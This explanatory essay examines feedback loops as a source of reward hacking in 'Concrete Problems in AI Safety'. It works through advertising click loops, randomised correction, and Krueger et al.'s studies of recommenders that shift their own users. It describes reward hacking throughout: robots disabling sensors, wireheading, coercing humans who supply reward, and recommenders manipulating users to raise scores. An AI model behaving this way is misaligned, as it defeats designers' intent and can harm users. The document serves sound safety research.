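# Feedback loops as a source of reward hacking in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

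## The six sources of reward hacking in the 2016 paper

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system scores well on the objective function its designers wrote, but in a way that defeats what they wanted. The objective function is the formula whose value training increases. In reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error, it is called the reward. Designers rarely have a formula for what they care about, so they use a measurable proxy, such as the number of clicks on an advertisement for how useful people find it. Proxies fail in several ways, including through feedback loops, in which the system's own output boosts the measurements that guide its next actions.

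Feedback loops are counted among the causes of reward hacking because six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley included them in a list of causes published in June 2016. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), describes five research problems concerning accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Two of the five begin with a wrong objective: a system may cause negative side effects by damaging things its objective doesn't mention, or it may hack its reward. A third, scalable oversight, arises when the objective is good but takes too many resources to check often. The other two, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift, concern the learning process: a system may try something disastrous in order to learn from it, or repeat behaviour it learned in training in a setting where that behaviour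 does harm.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates all five of its problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Suppose its designers reward it for an office free of messes. The goal is a clean office, and the proxy is what the robot's sensors register. The robot can then disable its vision so that it finds no messes, cover messes with something it can't see through, or hide from the people who would tell it about new ones. If the designers instead reward it for each mess it cleans, it can make messes to clean. Amodei and colleagues point out that, from the agent's point of view, a flaw in the reward is simply part of how its environment works, so exploiting it is as valid a strategy as any other.

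Amodei and colleagues argue that wrong objectives emerge from general causes that make the right one hard to choose, and that work on those causes could benefit many systems. They consider and reject the view that such cases have only careless designers in common and that the remedy is to write a better objective each time. The six sources are their list of general causes. The list therefore depends on the claim that each entry produces the same kind of failure, and that claim is hardest to defend for the feedback loop.

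### The feedback-loop entry

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a feedback loop as a component of an objective function that can reinforce itself until it drowns out or severely distorts what the designer meant the function to represent. Its example is an algorithm that places advertisements and shows the more popular ones in larger type. The larger type makes them more popular still, so an advertisement with a brief burst of popularity can become permanently dominant. This effect drowns out the information that clicks should have given about which advertisements are most useful.

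Amodei and colleagues call feedback loops a special case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Ordinarily, strong optimisation breaks the correlation between the proxy and the goal, but in a feedback loop the self-amplifying component breaks it. Whether this still counts as Goodhart's law is open to dispute.

The feedback loop entry doesn't fit well with the paper's earlier general description of reward hacking, in which the objective admits some clever "easy" solution. In the advertising example, the algorithm follows a display rule and nobody finds such a solution. Amodei and colleagues attribute the problem to "the positive feedback inherent in the deployment strategy", meaning how the operators use the system. The robot that makes messes in order to clean them also repeats a cycle, and it is plainly gaming its reward, but nothing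 is amplified because it earns the same reward for the tenth mess as for the first. A repeating cycle is therefore not enough for a feedback loop in the 2016 sense, and gaming the reward doesn't seem to be necessary for one.

### The other five sources

The first source is *partially observed goals*. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent experiences its reward directly. Real tasks, though, involve bringing the outside world into some state, which the agent can confirm only through imperfect senses, so designers end up rewarding what the senses register. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can then earn its reward by closing its eyes. In theory, there is always a reward function based only on the agent's actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective. One can construct it by replacing the unknown state of the world with the agent's probabilities over the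 possible states. In practice, this function often involves such complicated long-term dependencies that designers cannot use it.

*Complicated systems* are open to reward hacking for the same reason that long programs have bugs. The more complex the agent and the more strategies it has available, the more likely one of them is to reach the reward by an unintended route. The paper's example is that an agent could in principle execute arbitrary code from inside the video game Super Mario, and it would then not need to play the game to earn points.

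*Abstract rewards* refer to concepts that no sensor measures, such as whether someone has met a conceptual goal. Designers may have to train a neural network to recognise the concept, and neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs that exploit their errors. A learned reward also covers many dimensions, and an agent may be able to hack it if its values are absurdly high along even one.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists *Goodhart's law* as a separate source of reward hacking, in which a measure correlates with success only until an agent optimizes it. In the paper's example, a designer notices that a cleaning robot's success is ordinarily proportional to the rate at which it uses up supplies such as bleach, and so rewards it for using them. The robot may then use more bleach than the office needs, or pour it down the drain.

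*Environmental embedding* means that a physical device has to compute the reward, even one as abstract as the score in a board game. An agent that can act broadly enough could tamper with the sensor that counts the score and give itself any reward it likes, which is called wireheading. Amodei and colleagues find this especially worrying when a human is part of the device, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They expect wireheading to be a particularly difficult form of reward hacking to avoid.

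They do not rank the six sources or compare them point by point, but their descriptions support a comparison.

| Source | Where the gap between objective and intent arises | Does it take a capable agent? | Does the gap grow over time by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | Between the world and the agent's senses | No: closing its eyes is enough | No |
| Complicated systems | In flaws of the machinery around the agent | Usually: more available strategies mean more hacks | No |
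| Abstract rewards | In the errors of a learned reward | It takes enough search to reach the errors | No |
| Goodhart's law | In a correlation that holds only in ordinary conditions | It takes strong optimisation | No: it widens with optimisation |
| Feedback loops | Between the system's past output and its present measurements | No: a fixed display rule is enough | Yes, until something saturates |
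| Environmental embedding | In the physical device that computes the reward | Yes: it must be able to reach the device | No |

Feedback loops differ from the other five sources in the last column of the table. If the robot that pours bleach away never changes its behaviour, the gap between its reward and a clean office is about as wide after a year as it was on the first day. If the advertising system keeps the same display rule, the gap continues to widen, because the rule keeps producing the evidence it acts on. The gap grows with time alone, whereas elsewhere in the table it grows through search or ingenuity. An agent could also learn of a loop and drive it on purpose. The 2016 definition doesn't distinguish between that agent and the unthinking display rule.

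### How serious, and what to do about it

Amodei and colleagues were not very worried about feedback loops in the systems of their time. They wrote that operators would catch an advertising system with an obviously broken feedback loop in testing, or replace it when its results turned bad, and would lose revenue only temporarily. They expected more severe problems with more complicated reward functions and with agents that act over longer timescales. They also warned that reward hacking can go undetected inside a larger system, and that an agent that has found an easy source of high reward is unlikely to stop using it.

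The reassurance applies only to loops that are *obviously* broken. An advertisement that has become permanently dominant also has many clicks, so an operator who looks only at clicks may well consider it a success.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists ten defences, all of which it calls preliminary, and only its description of reward pretraining mentions feedback by name. The designers train a reward function in advance by supervised learning, with no interaction between agent and environment, and then fix it. They can train it on examples of situations paired with rewards, or use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recorded behaviour. This prevents the feedback loop because nothing the agent does afterwards can alter the function. The paper acknowledges that the reward function can learn nothing further after pretraining, which may create other vulnerabilities.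 This would be a serious drawback for an advertising system. An estimate of usefulness fixed in January would not account for advertisements introduced in February, and the defence would exclude the click data that could correct it.

The paper does not apply reward capping to feedback loops, though capping could help. A cap limits how far one component of the reward can outweigh the rest, which matters when that component amplifies itself. The suggestion that designers may need to cap total reward, and not just reward at each step, also seems apt for loops, since they build up over many rounds. But a cap cannot stop the wrong advertisement from reaching the maximum reward, just as it cannot stop the robot from closing its eyes.

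Variable indifference would let an agent optimise some variables in its environment while putting no optimisation pressure on others. For example, it might maximise reward without trying to change the reward function or manipulate human behaviour. This could help with any feedback loop that runs through people, because it would remove the agent's incentive to influence them. It would help less with the advertising loop the paper describes, because nothing in that loop optimises for making one advertisement popular, so there is no such pressure to redirect. The larger type would still attract clicks even if the algorithm were indifferent to that effect.

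### What later accounts did with the category

Few later writers kept feedback loops as a separate class. Wikipedia's article *Reward hacking* lists the self-reinforcing loop as a distinct source, but only when summarising the 2016 paper. In her blog post *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Lilian Weng (2024) condensed the list to four points: imperfect observation, complexity, abstract concepts, and the conflict that comes from optimising a reward very hard. She treated the loop as a special case of the last point, using the advertising example, and covered tampering separately. Her own top-level division is between a misspecified environment or goal and interference with the reward mechanism itself.

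Weng also passes on a finer account of Goodhart's law, which Garrabrant proposed in 2017. It has four variants:

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise.
- Extremal: selection pushes the system into conditions unlike those in which the proxy worked.
- Causal: proxy and goal correlate without the proxy causing the goal, so acting on the proxy may leave the goal where it was.
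- Adversarial: optimising a proxy gives adversaries an incentive to tie their own goals to it.

None of these descriptions neatly fits a proxy that depends on its own past values, which is some reason to doubt that Goodhart's law fully covers feedback loops.

Feedback loops have mostly disappeared as a separate category in newer taxonomies. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses six categories: specification gaming, reward tampering, proxy optimisation, objective misalignment, exploitation patterns and wireheading. A system that pursues click-through rate at the expense of user satisfaction falls under proxy optimisation. The paper's detector for that category tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over windows of 50 timesteps and raises a flag when it drops more than 0.5 below the level expected from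 early training. A feedback loop might well trigger the detector, but so would a robot wasting bleach, and the two problems need different fixes.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses only two broad categories, a flawed reward signal and an insufficiently constrained environment, and distinguishes them by whether designers would revise the reward or fix the environment. The advertising loop falls on the boundary, which the survey describes as fuzzy, because its operators could either stop counting clicks or stop enlarging the ads that get the most clicks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists four mechanisms, none of which is a feedback loop: exploiting learned rewards, exploiting test suites, manipulating the execution environment, and neglecting qualities the score leaves out.

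In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) merged 92,761 rows from eleven public datasets and sorted them into style gaming, sycophancy, evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. Feedback loops are probably missing from this list partly because of how the data is divided into items. In the main test, a detector reads one task prompt and one model's response, sometimes a long record of tool use, and judges whether the response is a hack. A loop that builds up across thousands of users can't be detected from one prompt and response. The categories also depend on what the eleven datasets happen to contain, so the absence of loops is weak evidence that they are rare or harmless.

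The nearest thing to a surviving heir is in a survey from Fudan University. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort hacks by what the model exploits: surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the environment. They define the gap between the true objective *r\** and the proxy *r̃*, for a prompt *x* and an output *y*, as

Δ(*x*, *y*) = *r\**(*x*, *y*) − *r̃*(*x*, *y*).

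Nothing in this formula refers to time, so two systems with the same prompt and the same output have the same gap even if their histories differ. In a feedback loop, that history matters. Their theory includes history in another part, which they call evaluator–policy co-adaptation. Developers retrain or strengthen the evaluator, the model adapts to the new evaluator, and the two may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. This loop continues only if developers keep revising the evaluator, whereas the advertising loop needs only a display rule and a stream of visitors.

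## Advertisements that grow with their clicks

Amodei and colleagues describe the advertising loop in three sentences and credit it to *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, by Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012). That paper studies how Bing, Microsoft's search engine, places ads on its result pages. Bing scores each candidate ad by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated probability that the user will click. It puts the highest-scoring ads in the main column, where users are more likely to notice them, and others in the sidebar.

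Bottou and colleagues describe three kinds of feedback. Users who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore them or switch to another search engine. Advertisers change their bids based on the return on their spending. The ads that the system displays determine the click data that its operators use to train later models. This third kind is the closest to the loop in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but the July 2013 version of the Bing study has no example about font sizes.

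A font-size example does appear in another work that Amodei and colleagues cite nearby, *Machine Learning* (2014), a Google workshop paper by Sculley, Davydov and colleagues on the hidden maintenance costs of machine learning. A 2016 blog summary with the same title reproduces the passage. One part of a news site predicts how often readers will click on each headline, and another chooses the headline's font size. If the font-size module starts to use the click rate as an input, larger type brings more clicks, which lead to still larger type. Sculley and colleagues imagine that such a system would "gradually and endlessly increase the size of all headlines". This failure differs from the one in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", where one ad wins at the expense of the rest.

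Bottou's conference talk *Two big challenges in machine learning* (2015) describes a version with two teams. A red team chooses which recommendations to display, including a few random ones to discover good items it has overlooked. A blue team chooses fonts and colours for the whole page. Its software predicts that users won't like the random recommendations and puts them in smaller type. Few people click on them, so the red team concludes that there is little left to discover and reduces its exploration. Both teams have done their jobs competently, but neither can see the feedback loop from its own side.

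*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) distinguishes direct from hidden feedback loops. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world, as when one selects the products on a web page and another selects the reviews beside them. The systems can belong to different companies. For example, two investment firms' stock-market models can affect each other through their trades. The ad algorithm in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is a direct loop if one program both counts the clicks and sets the font size.

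Operators may also fail to catch a broken advertising loop in testing. Sculley and colleagues argue that feedback makes a model's behaviour hard to predict before release, and that loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when operators seldom update the model. An afternoon's test, for example, would miss a loop that takes three months to build up.

### When a lucky advertisement stays ahead

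Does larger type for popular ads really send a briefly popular ad to permanent dominance? It depends on how sharply the display responds to clicks. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that each new click goes to one of two ads, with probability proportional to

appeal × (past clicks)^*g*.

Appeal is how attractive the ad is at a standard size, and the exponent *g* is the strength of the feedback. Ad A has an appeal of 0.05 and has 60 clicks after a lucky burst. Ad B is better, with an appeal of 0.06, but has only 40 clicks.

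| Feedback *g* | A's share of the next clicks | Where A's 60% share of all clicks is heading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | Down to 45% |
| 0.5 | 51% | Down to 41% |
| 1 | 56% | Down towards zero, very slowly |
| 2 | 65% | Up towards 100%, unless luck intervenes early |

With *g* = 1, an ad with twice the clicks gets twice the boost. The weights are 0.05 × 60 = 3 for A and 0.06 × 40 = 2.4 for B, so A receives 3/5.4, or 56%, of new clicks. This is less than the 60% of clicks A already has, so its share falls. With *g* = 2, the weights are 0.05 × 60² = 180 and 0.06 × 40² = 96, so A receives 65% of new clicks and its share rises.

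The tipping point is the share at which an ad's portion of new clicks equals its portion of old ones. Write *s* for A's share. For *g* = 2, the condition is

0.05*s*² / (0.05*s*² + 0.06(1 − *s*)²) = *s*,

which simplifies to 0.05*s* = 0.06(1 − *s*), and so *s* = 0.06/0.11, or about 55%. Above that share the worse ad tends to pull away, and below it the better ad recovers. For a lead of 60% to be self-sustaining with these two appeals, *g* has to exceed about 1.45.

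So the worse ad can stay dominant only if the response is more than proportional. Mathematicians have studied the same process as balls falling into bins, or as an urn that gains balls of the colours drawn from it. In *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher (2002) let each ball choose a bin with probability proportional to the number of balls already there, raised to a power. They found that the bins even out when the power is below one, and that one bin takes over when it is above one. When the power is exactly one and the bins are equally attractive, the shares settle at values that depend on early luck. Under proportional feedback, a lucky ad can therefore keep its lead over an equally good ad, but it can't stay ahead of a better one indefinitely.

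B may take a long time to overtake A, however. On the model's average path with *g* = 1, B needs about 800 further clicks across the two ads to draw level, and more than 40,000 to have twice as many clicks as A. An advertising campaign could easily end first. Proportional feedback also distorts the measure when the more appealing ad wins, since an ad that is only 20% more appealing eventually gets nearly all the clicks.

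A more than proportional response seems plausible. If the system increases both an ad's type size and how often it appears in proportion to its clicks, the two effects multiply and *g* is 2. Ranking can produce an even sharper response, because when two ads compete for one top position, a one-click lead can decide which of them gets it.

### Correcting for prominence

The fix starts by separating an ad's appeal from its prominence, which is how noticeable its size or position makes it. Suppose the system showed each ad 1,000 times, A at a relative size of 1.2 and B at 0.667, and that clicks rise in proportion to size. A would get 60 clicks and B 40. Dividing by views alone gives 6% and 4%, which makes the worse ad look better. Dividing by both views and size gives the true appeals, 60/(1,000 × 1.2) = 0.05 for A and 40/(1,000 × 0.667) = 0.06 for B. If the system used these corrected figures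 to choose type sizes, the burst of clicks would no longer have a lasting effect on them.

Search companies use a similar correction for position. In the click model that Bottou describes as common, the probability of a click is a position effect multiplied by an item effect. The system can then sort items by item effect and fill the best positions first. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the position effect, but the true effect can vary with what the user is looking for.

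Bottou gives an example with two contexts. The true effects of the top and lower positions are 0.8 and 0.2 in the first context, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the second. A model with a single position curve has to estimate something in between, such as 0.7 and 0.3. In the first context, if an item with an appeal of 0.10 is on top and a better one, with 0.12, is below, the top item gets clicks on 8% of views and the better item on 2.4%. Dividing by 0.7 and 0.3 gives estimated appeals of 0.114 and 0.08, so the system keeps the worse item on top and repeats the mistake each time it is retrained on data from that layout. In the second context, the model overestimates the appeal of whichever item is below, so the two can keep changing places.

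The operators had corrected for prominence, but an error in their correction let the feedback loop return. An initial layout with the wrong item on top was enough to start it, even without a burst of lucky clicks.

### Randomisation and the Bing experiment

Click records alone can't show how much prominence affects clicks, because the system chose the display for reasons that also affect clicks. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with three hours of Bing data, which they used to check whether the second ad in the main column does better beneath a strong first ad. Users clicked on the second ad on 7.5% of pages where the first ad had a high estimated click probability, and on 6.2% of the others. But when they separated pages by the second ad's own estimated click probability, the relation reversed in both groups. Beneath a strong first ad, the second ad's click rate was 4.8% instead of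 5.1% in the low-probability group, and 15.6% instead of 18.1% in the high-probability group. They think the likely explanation is that people who search intending to buy click more on every ad.

Their remedy is to vary the display at random. When an ad's prominence is random, neither its past popularity nor the user's intentions can explain why prominent ads get more clicks. Random variation also lets operators estimate the results of a policy they have not tried. Suppose the system shows an ad in large or small type with equal probability, and users click 5% of the time on the large version and 4% on the small. If it had used large type 80% of the time, the click rate would have been 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 4% = 4.8%.

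Importance weighting extends this calculation to settings that vary continuously. Each recorded page *i* has an outcome *yᵢ*, such as its number of clicks, and a random setting *mᵢ*. The estimate for the new policy is the average of *yᵢwᵢ*, where

*wᵢ* = (probability of *mᵢ* under the new policy) / (probability of *mᵢ* under the policy that collected the data).

A page gets double weight if the new policy would choose its setting twice as often. Very large weights make the estimate unreliable because a few rare pages can dominate it. Bottou and colleagues therefore discard pages whose weights exceed a ceiling and calculate how much error this could introduce. The uncertainty grows sharply for policies unlike anything in the data.

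In the main experiment, the researchers randomised the reserve, the minimum score an ad needs to appear in the main column. They multiplied it by a random number that averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95% of pages. From 22 million result pages over five weeks, they estimated how many ads, clicks and dollars each page would have produced with higher or lower reserves. To check the estimates, they ran a second bucket of traffic of the same size with reserves about 18% lower, and its results closely matched the estimates. Compared with unmodified traffic, randomisation produced a small but statistically significant increase in main-column ads and no significant change in clicks or revenue.

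This is good evidence that an operator can measure the effect of prominence on a working system. However, the estimates assume that users and advertisers do not react to the change, which Bottou and colleagues call the isolation assumption. To be consistent with it, they assigned individual page views to buckets without regard to who the user was. A user who grew tired of advertisements would have carried that fatigue into every bucket, so the close match in the second bucket doesn't test the assumption. Bottou and colleagues recommend watching other measures, such as human ratings of ad relevance, for signs that the assumption is failing. They also outline a way to estimate how advertisers would adjust their bids after a very small change, but describe the wider programme, which includes users, as not yet fully realised.

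Randomisation thus breaks the training loop but not the slower loops through people's habits and budgets. It also has to cover everything that responds to clicks. In Bottou's talk, the red team randomised its recommendations, but the blue team's fonts, which also responded to clicks, spoiled the experiment.

Another experiment in the Bing study, on 12 million pages, concerns a setting that resembles *g*, the squashing exponent. Lahaie and McAfee proposed in 2011 to raise an ad's estimated appeal to this power before multiplying it by the bid. A power below one makes the ranking depend less on estimated clicks and more on bids. They meant it to allow for uncertain estimates, but it should also dampen a popularity loop. However, truly better ads also lose some of their advantage, and rich advertisers gain.

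### Displayed popularity and human choice

*g* depends partly on the people who click, although the model treats it as a property of the system. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) measured the effect of displayed popularity in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers assigned each of the others to one of eight separate "worlds", which also showed how many times its earlier visitors had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with no downloads, so differences between them could come only from chance and from participants' influence on one another.

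The download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so, and they made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, in which the site listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, ranked 26th of 48 among participants who chose independently. Among those who saw download counts, it came first in one group and 40th in another. Appeal still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

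Salganik and Watts then tested something close to a lucky burst of popularity. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants, they inverted the popularity ranking partway through, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run. Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall.

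These results suggest that displaying popularity can hold a mediocre item well above its merits, but not permanently if another item is appealing enough. They don't give a value of *g* for advertisements. A download count is information about other people's taste, which a listener may sensibly use, whereas larger type only attracts attention. The ordered list both provides that information and attracts attention.

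### Whether the example is reward hacking at all

The methods that repaired the loop in this case all came from statistics, so one could object that the loop was just a measurement error. Bottou and colleagues compare the Bing data with a study of kidney stones, in which a less invasive treatment succeeded in 83% of patients and open surgery in 78%. Surgery was better for both small and large stones, but doctors had given the less invasive treatment mostly to patients with small stones, which are easier to treat. Nobody would call this reward hacking. An ad in large type has a similar advantage over other ads, and nothing in the advertising system seeks out that advantage.

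The loop also made the system worse at collecting clicks, which strengthens the objection. With A in large type and B in small, the two ads together earned 100 clicks from 1,000 views each. With the sizes exchanged, B would earn 72 and A 33, a total of 105. A robot that closes its eyes, by contrast, gets its reward. Amodei and colleagues expect a broken advertising loop to lose revenue, which is odd if the system has hacked an objective closely tied to revenue.

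The best case for calling the ad example reward hacking rests on what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" takes the objective to be. The paper describes its original intent as "to use clicks to assess which ads are most useful", and the feedback drowns out this assessment. On that reading, the score is each ad's measured popularity. An ad displayed more prominently gets more clicks and scores well, and the system acts on the score even though it no longer reflects usefulness. The paper's account of reward hacking also covers solutions that are "valid in some literal sense" but miss the designer's intent, and the top-scoring ad really does have the most clicks. Because the paper lists causes of reward hacking rather than motives, the list can include a display rule that has no motives.

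The reply justifies including feedback loops in a list of causes, but it doesn't make the advertising example a case of gaming. By the same reasoning, the kidney doctors' case would also count as gaming if their hospital began to assign patients by the misleading success rates. The growing headlines described by Sculley and colleagues are a better illustration. Larger type can raise the click rate on every headline while making clicks a worse measure of what readers value, so the score improves as the page gets worse. This would clearly be gaming if a learner came to enlarge the type because doing so raised the score.

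Applying Goodhart's law to the loop raises a separate difficulty, because the advertising algorithm doesn't search for high scores. In the model, a simple rule with *g* = 2 is enough to produce the loop. By calling the loop a special case of the law, Amodei and colleagues concede that the mechanism is different and that only the symptom is the same.

There is still some case for calling this an example of Goodhart's law. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" quotes a version of the law about a metric that is "used as a target", which applies however weakly the metric is used. Clicks are a fair guide to appeal when *g* is zero and nobody acts on them. They start to exaggerate appeal as soon as the display depends on them, and they can favour the wrong ad if it depends on them strongly enough. The example therefore fits Goodhart's law if *g* counts as pressure on the measure, but not if pressure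 means a search for whatever scores highest.

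## Recommenders that change their own users

The advertising loop needed only a display rule, and nothing in it searched for a higher score. A recommender, the software that picks which articles or videos to show each user, may differ because its operators train it to raise a score, and its users can change in ways that raise that score. If the score measures how accurately the recommender predicts clicks, it can rise because the recommender learns what people like, but also because the recommendations narrow people's tastes or drive away those whose clicks are hard to predict.

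*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning system begins to improve its score by changing what there is to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is their name for a change in a system's incoming data caused by its own outputs. In a recommender, the mix of users can change, as when inflammatory news attracts readers with extreme views and puts off moderates. Individual users' interests can also change, since seeing a false story even once can make it seem more accurate. Such shifts are not always bad, since a collision alarm that works well changes its own data by preventing crashes. But Krueger and colleagues consider it a form of cheating for a news recommender to improve its accuracy by changing its readers, because the designers wanted good predictions about the readers they had and specified only accuracy.

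They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if not. A learner *pursues* the incentive when it behaves that way. These terms can help separate a system that is caught in a feedback loop from one that exploits it. A recommender that changes its users while the incentive to do so is hidden is only caught in the loop. It exploits the loop if training has led it to change them because that raises its score, even if it does nothing that resembles planning.

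### A worse answer now for an easier question later

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments to test which training methods reveal the incentive. They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on individual pieces of software.

In the supervised test, a learner predicts two numbers at every step, with no information to help it. The penalty is the squared error, and both targets are random with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first target, the second target's variance drops to zero on the next step, so the learner can predict it perfectly.

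The first target has a variance of 1, so the expected squared error is 1 for a prediction of zero and 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 for a prediction of 0.5. The worse prediction adds 0.25 to the error now but removes the whole variance of the second target from the error one step later. Suppose that variance is also 1. A learner that always predicts zero then has a total expected error of 2 per step, while one that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the first target gets a better score, about 1.25, despite its worse answers.

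Ordinary training doesn't find this trick, even though the incentive for it exists. Training adjusts each prediction to reduce the error on the current step, and moving away from zero only increases that error. The lower variance reduces error on later steps, but training doesn't credit the earlier prediction for it.

Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, can reveal it. Developers train many learners in parallel and compare their scores after a set number of steps, called the interval. The method then replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. Developers usually use this outer loop around ordinary training to find good settings, but it also copies what the learners have learned, so it can spread a behaviour that one learner found by chance. In the supervised test, the outer loop compares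 learners by their error on the last step of the interval. A learner that has moved above 0.5 tends to have a low error by then, so the outer loop copies it.

The reinforcement-learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

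Defecting raises the agent's reward by 1/2 immediately and lowers it by 1 on the next step. An agent that always defects therefore receives −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates receives 0. Krueger and colleagues set the weight on future rewards to zero, so the agent is supposed to defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means the agent accepts less reward now to face a better situation later. A recommender that behaved this way would give up reward now to change its users in ways that increase its reward later.

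Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Learners with population-based training often failed when the population was large, even though the loss and reward functions were the same. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the reinforcement-learning test. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

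They changed the algorithm to look for the causes. When they used a standard reinforcement-learning method as the outer loop and scored it on total reward over the interval, agents failed only if the interval was longer than one step. This suggests that an outer loop can restore the incentive to increase future reward, which the designers had removed. But agents trained with population-based training also failed with a one-step interval, which a longer time horizon can't explain.

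Their other explanation is that an agent's successive moves are correlated. Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward of each action, failed in 10 of 30 runs with no outer loop. If the agent's previous moves were evenly mixed, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, so cooperation can seem at least as good. The failure rate of one in three means little, because the agents always learned to defect unless Krueger and colleagues gave them an artificial memory of a badly rewarded defection and started them in the cooperative state.

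### Drift in a simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. The more a type of user likes the top article, the more likely that type is to return. Each time, that type's interest in that kind of article also rises, whether or not it liked the article. They ran 20 trials of 20 recommenders each, both with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps.

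With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, and users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, typically collapsing to a single type after a few hundred steps.

An accurate recommender might cause more drift just because it is good at finding articles people like, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop caused more drift than those without it, though at low accuracy they caused less. This is some evidence that the outer loop selected recommenders for changing their users as well as for predicting them. The evidence is less clear than that from the unit tests because drift makes users easier to predict, so comparing recommenders at equal accuracy does not fully separate the effects of accuracy and drift.

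The simulation can't show how much real users drift. The researchers wrote the change into its rules, so its users change even without the outer loop, and the researchers describe the environment as "an extremely crude representation of reality". The pattern also depended on a roughly even starting mix of users and on that mix changing faster than individual interests. Failing a unit test doesn't show that a system would harm anyone. A real product would do harm in this way only if its recommendations changed people in ways that raised its score and were bad for them.

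### Removing the incentive

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment, moving each one to a different copy after every step. When a learner makes a sacrifice to improve its situation, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. If there are more learners than steps in the interval, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop compares scores.

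In the unit tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, and every Q-learning agent passed. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, in which agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce drift with the outer loop, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies diverge as their users change, so a good recommendation in one may be a poor one in another. A real service that rotated recommenders between groups of users would probably have the same problem, since the groups would differ from the start.

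Even where context swapping works, it removes only the incentive to change users. Krueger and colleagues note that a behaviour may still occur incidentally without that incentive. A recommender could stop exploiting the feedback loop but still be affected by it, like the advertising system with its fixed display rule.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed limiting how a recommender changes its users' preferences. They focused on recommenders trained for long-run results, which have a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. Their method uses records of past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change preferences, and penalises changes outside a range that the designers consider safe. One option is to base that range on how preferences would change without the recommender's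 interference. They tested the method only on simulated users, and someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable.

### What live recommenders change

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) documents a feedback loop on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In 2022, the platform ran a week-long campaign of videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the videos' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users until each had received one. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day. The paper compares 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others and finds that the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

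The likely reason is that the recommender had rarely shown some users celebrity content, so it had little evidence that they liked it until they responded to the campaign. Afterwards it recommended more videos in related categories, such as games and anime. Luo and colleagues checked whether the campaign had instead worked as an advertisement for celebrities by separating what the system recommended from how often people watched it. Recommendations increased most in categories close to celebrity entertainment. People watched recommended videos more often in nearly all categories, and this increase had no significant relation to celebrity content. The researchers conclude that the recommender had mostly discovered existing tastes.

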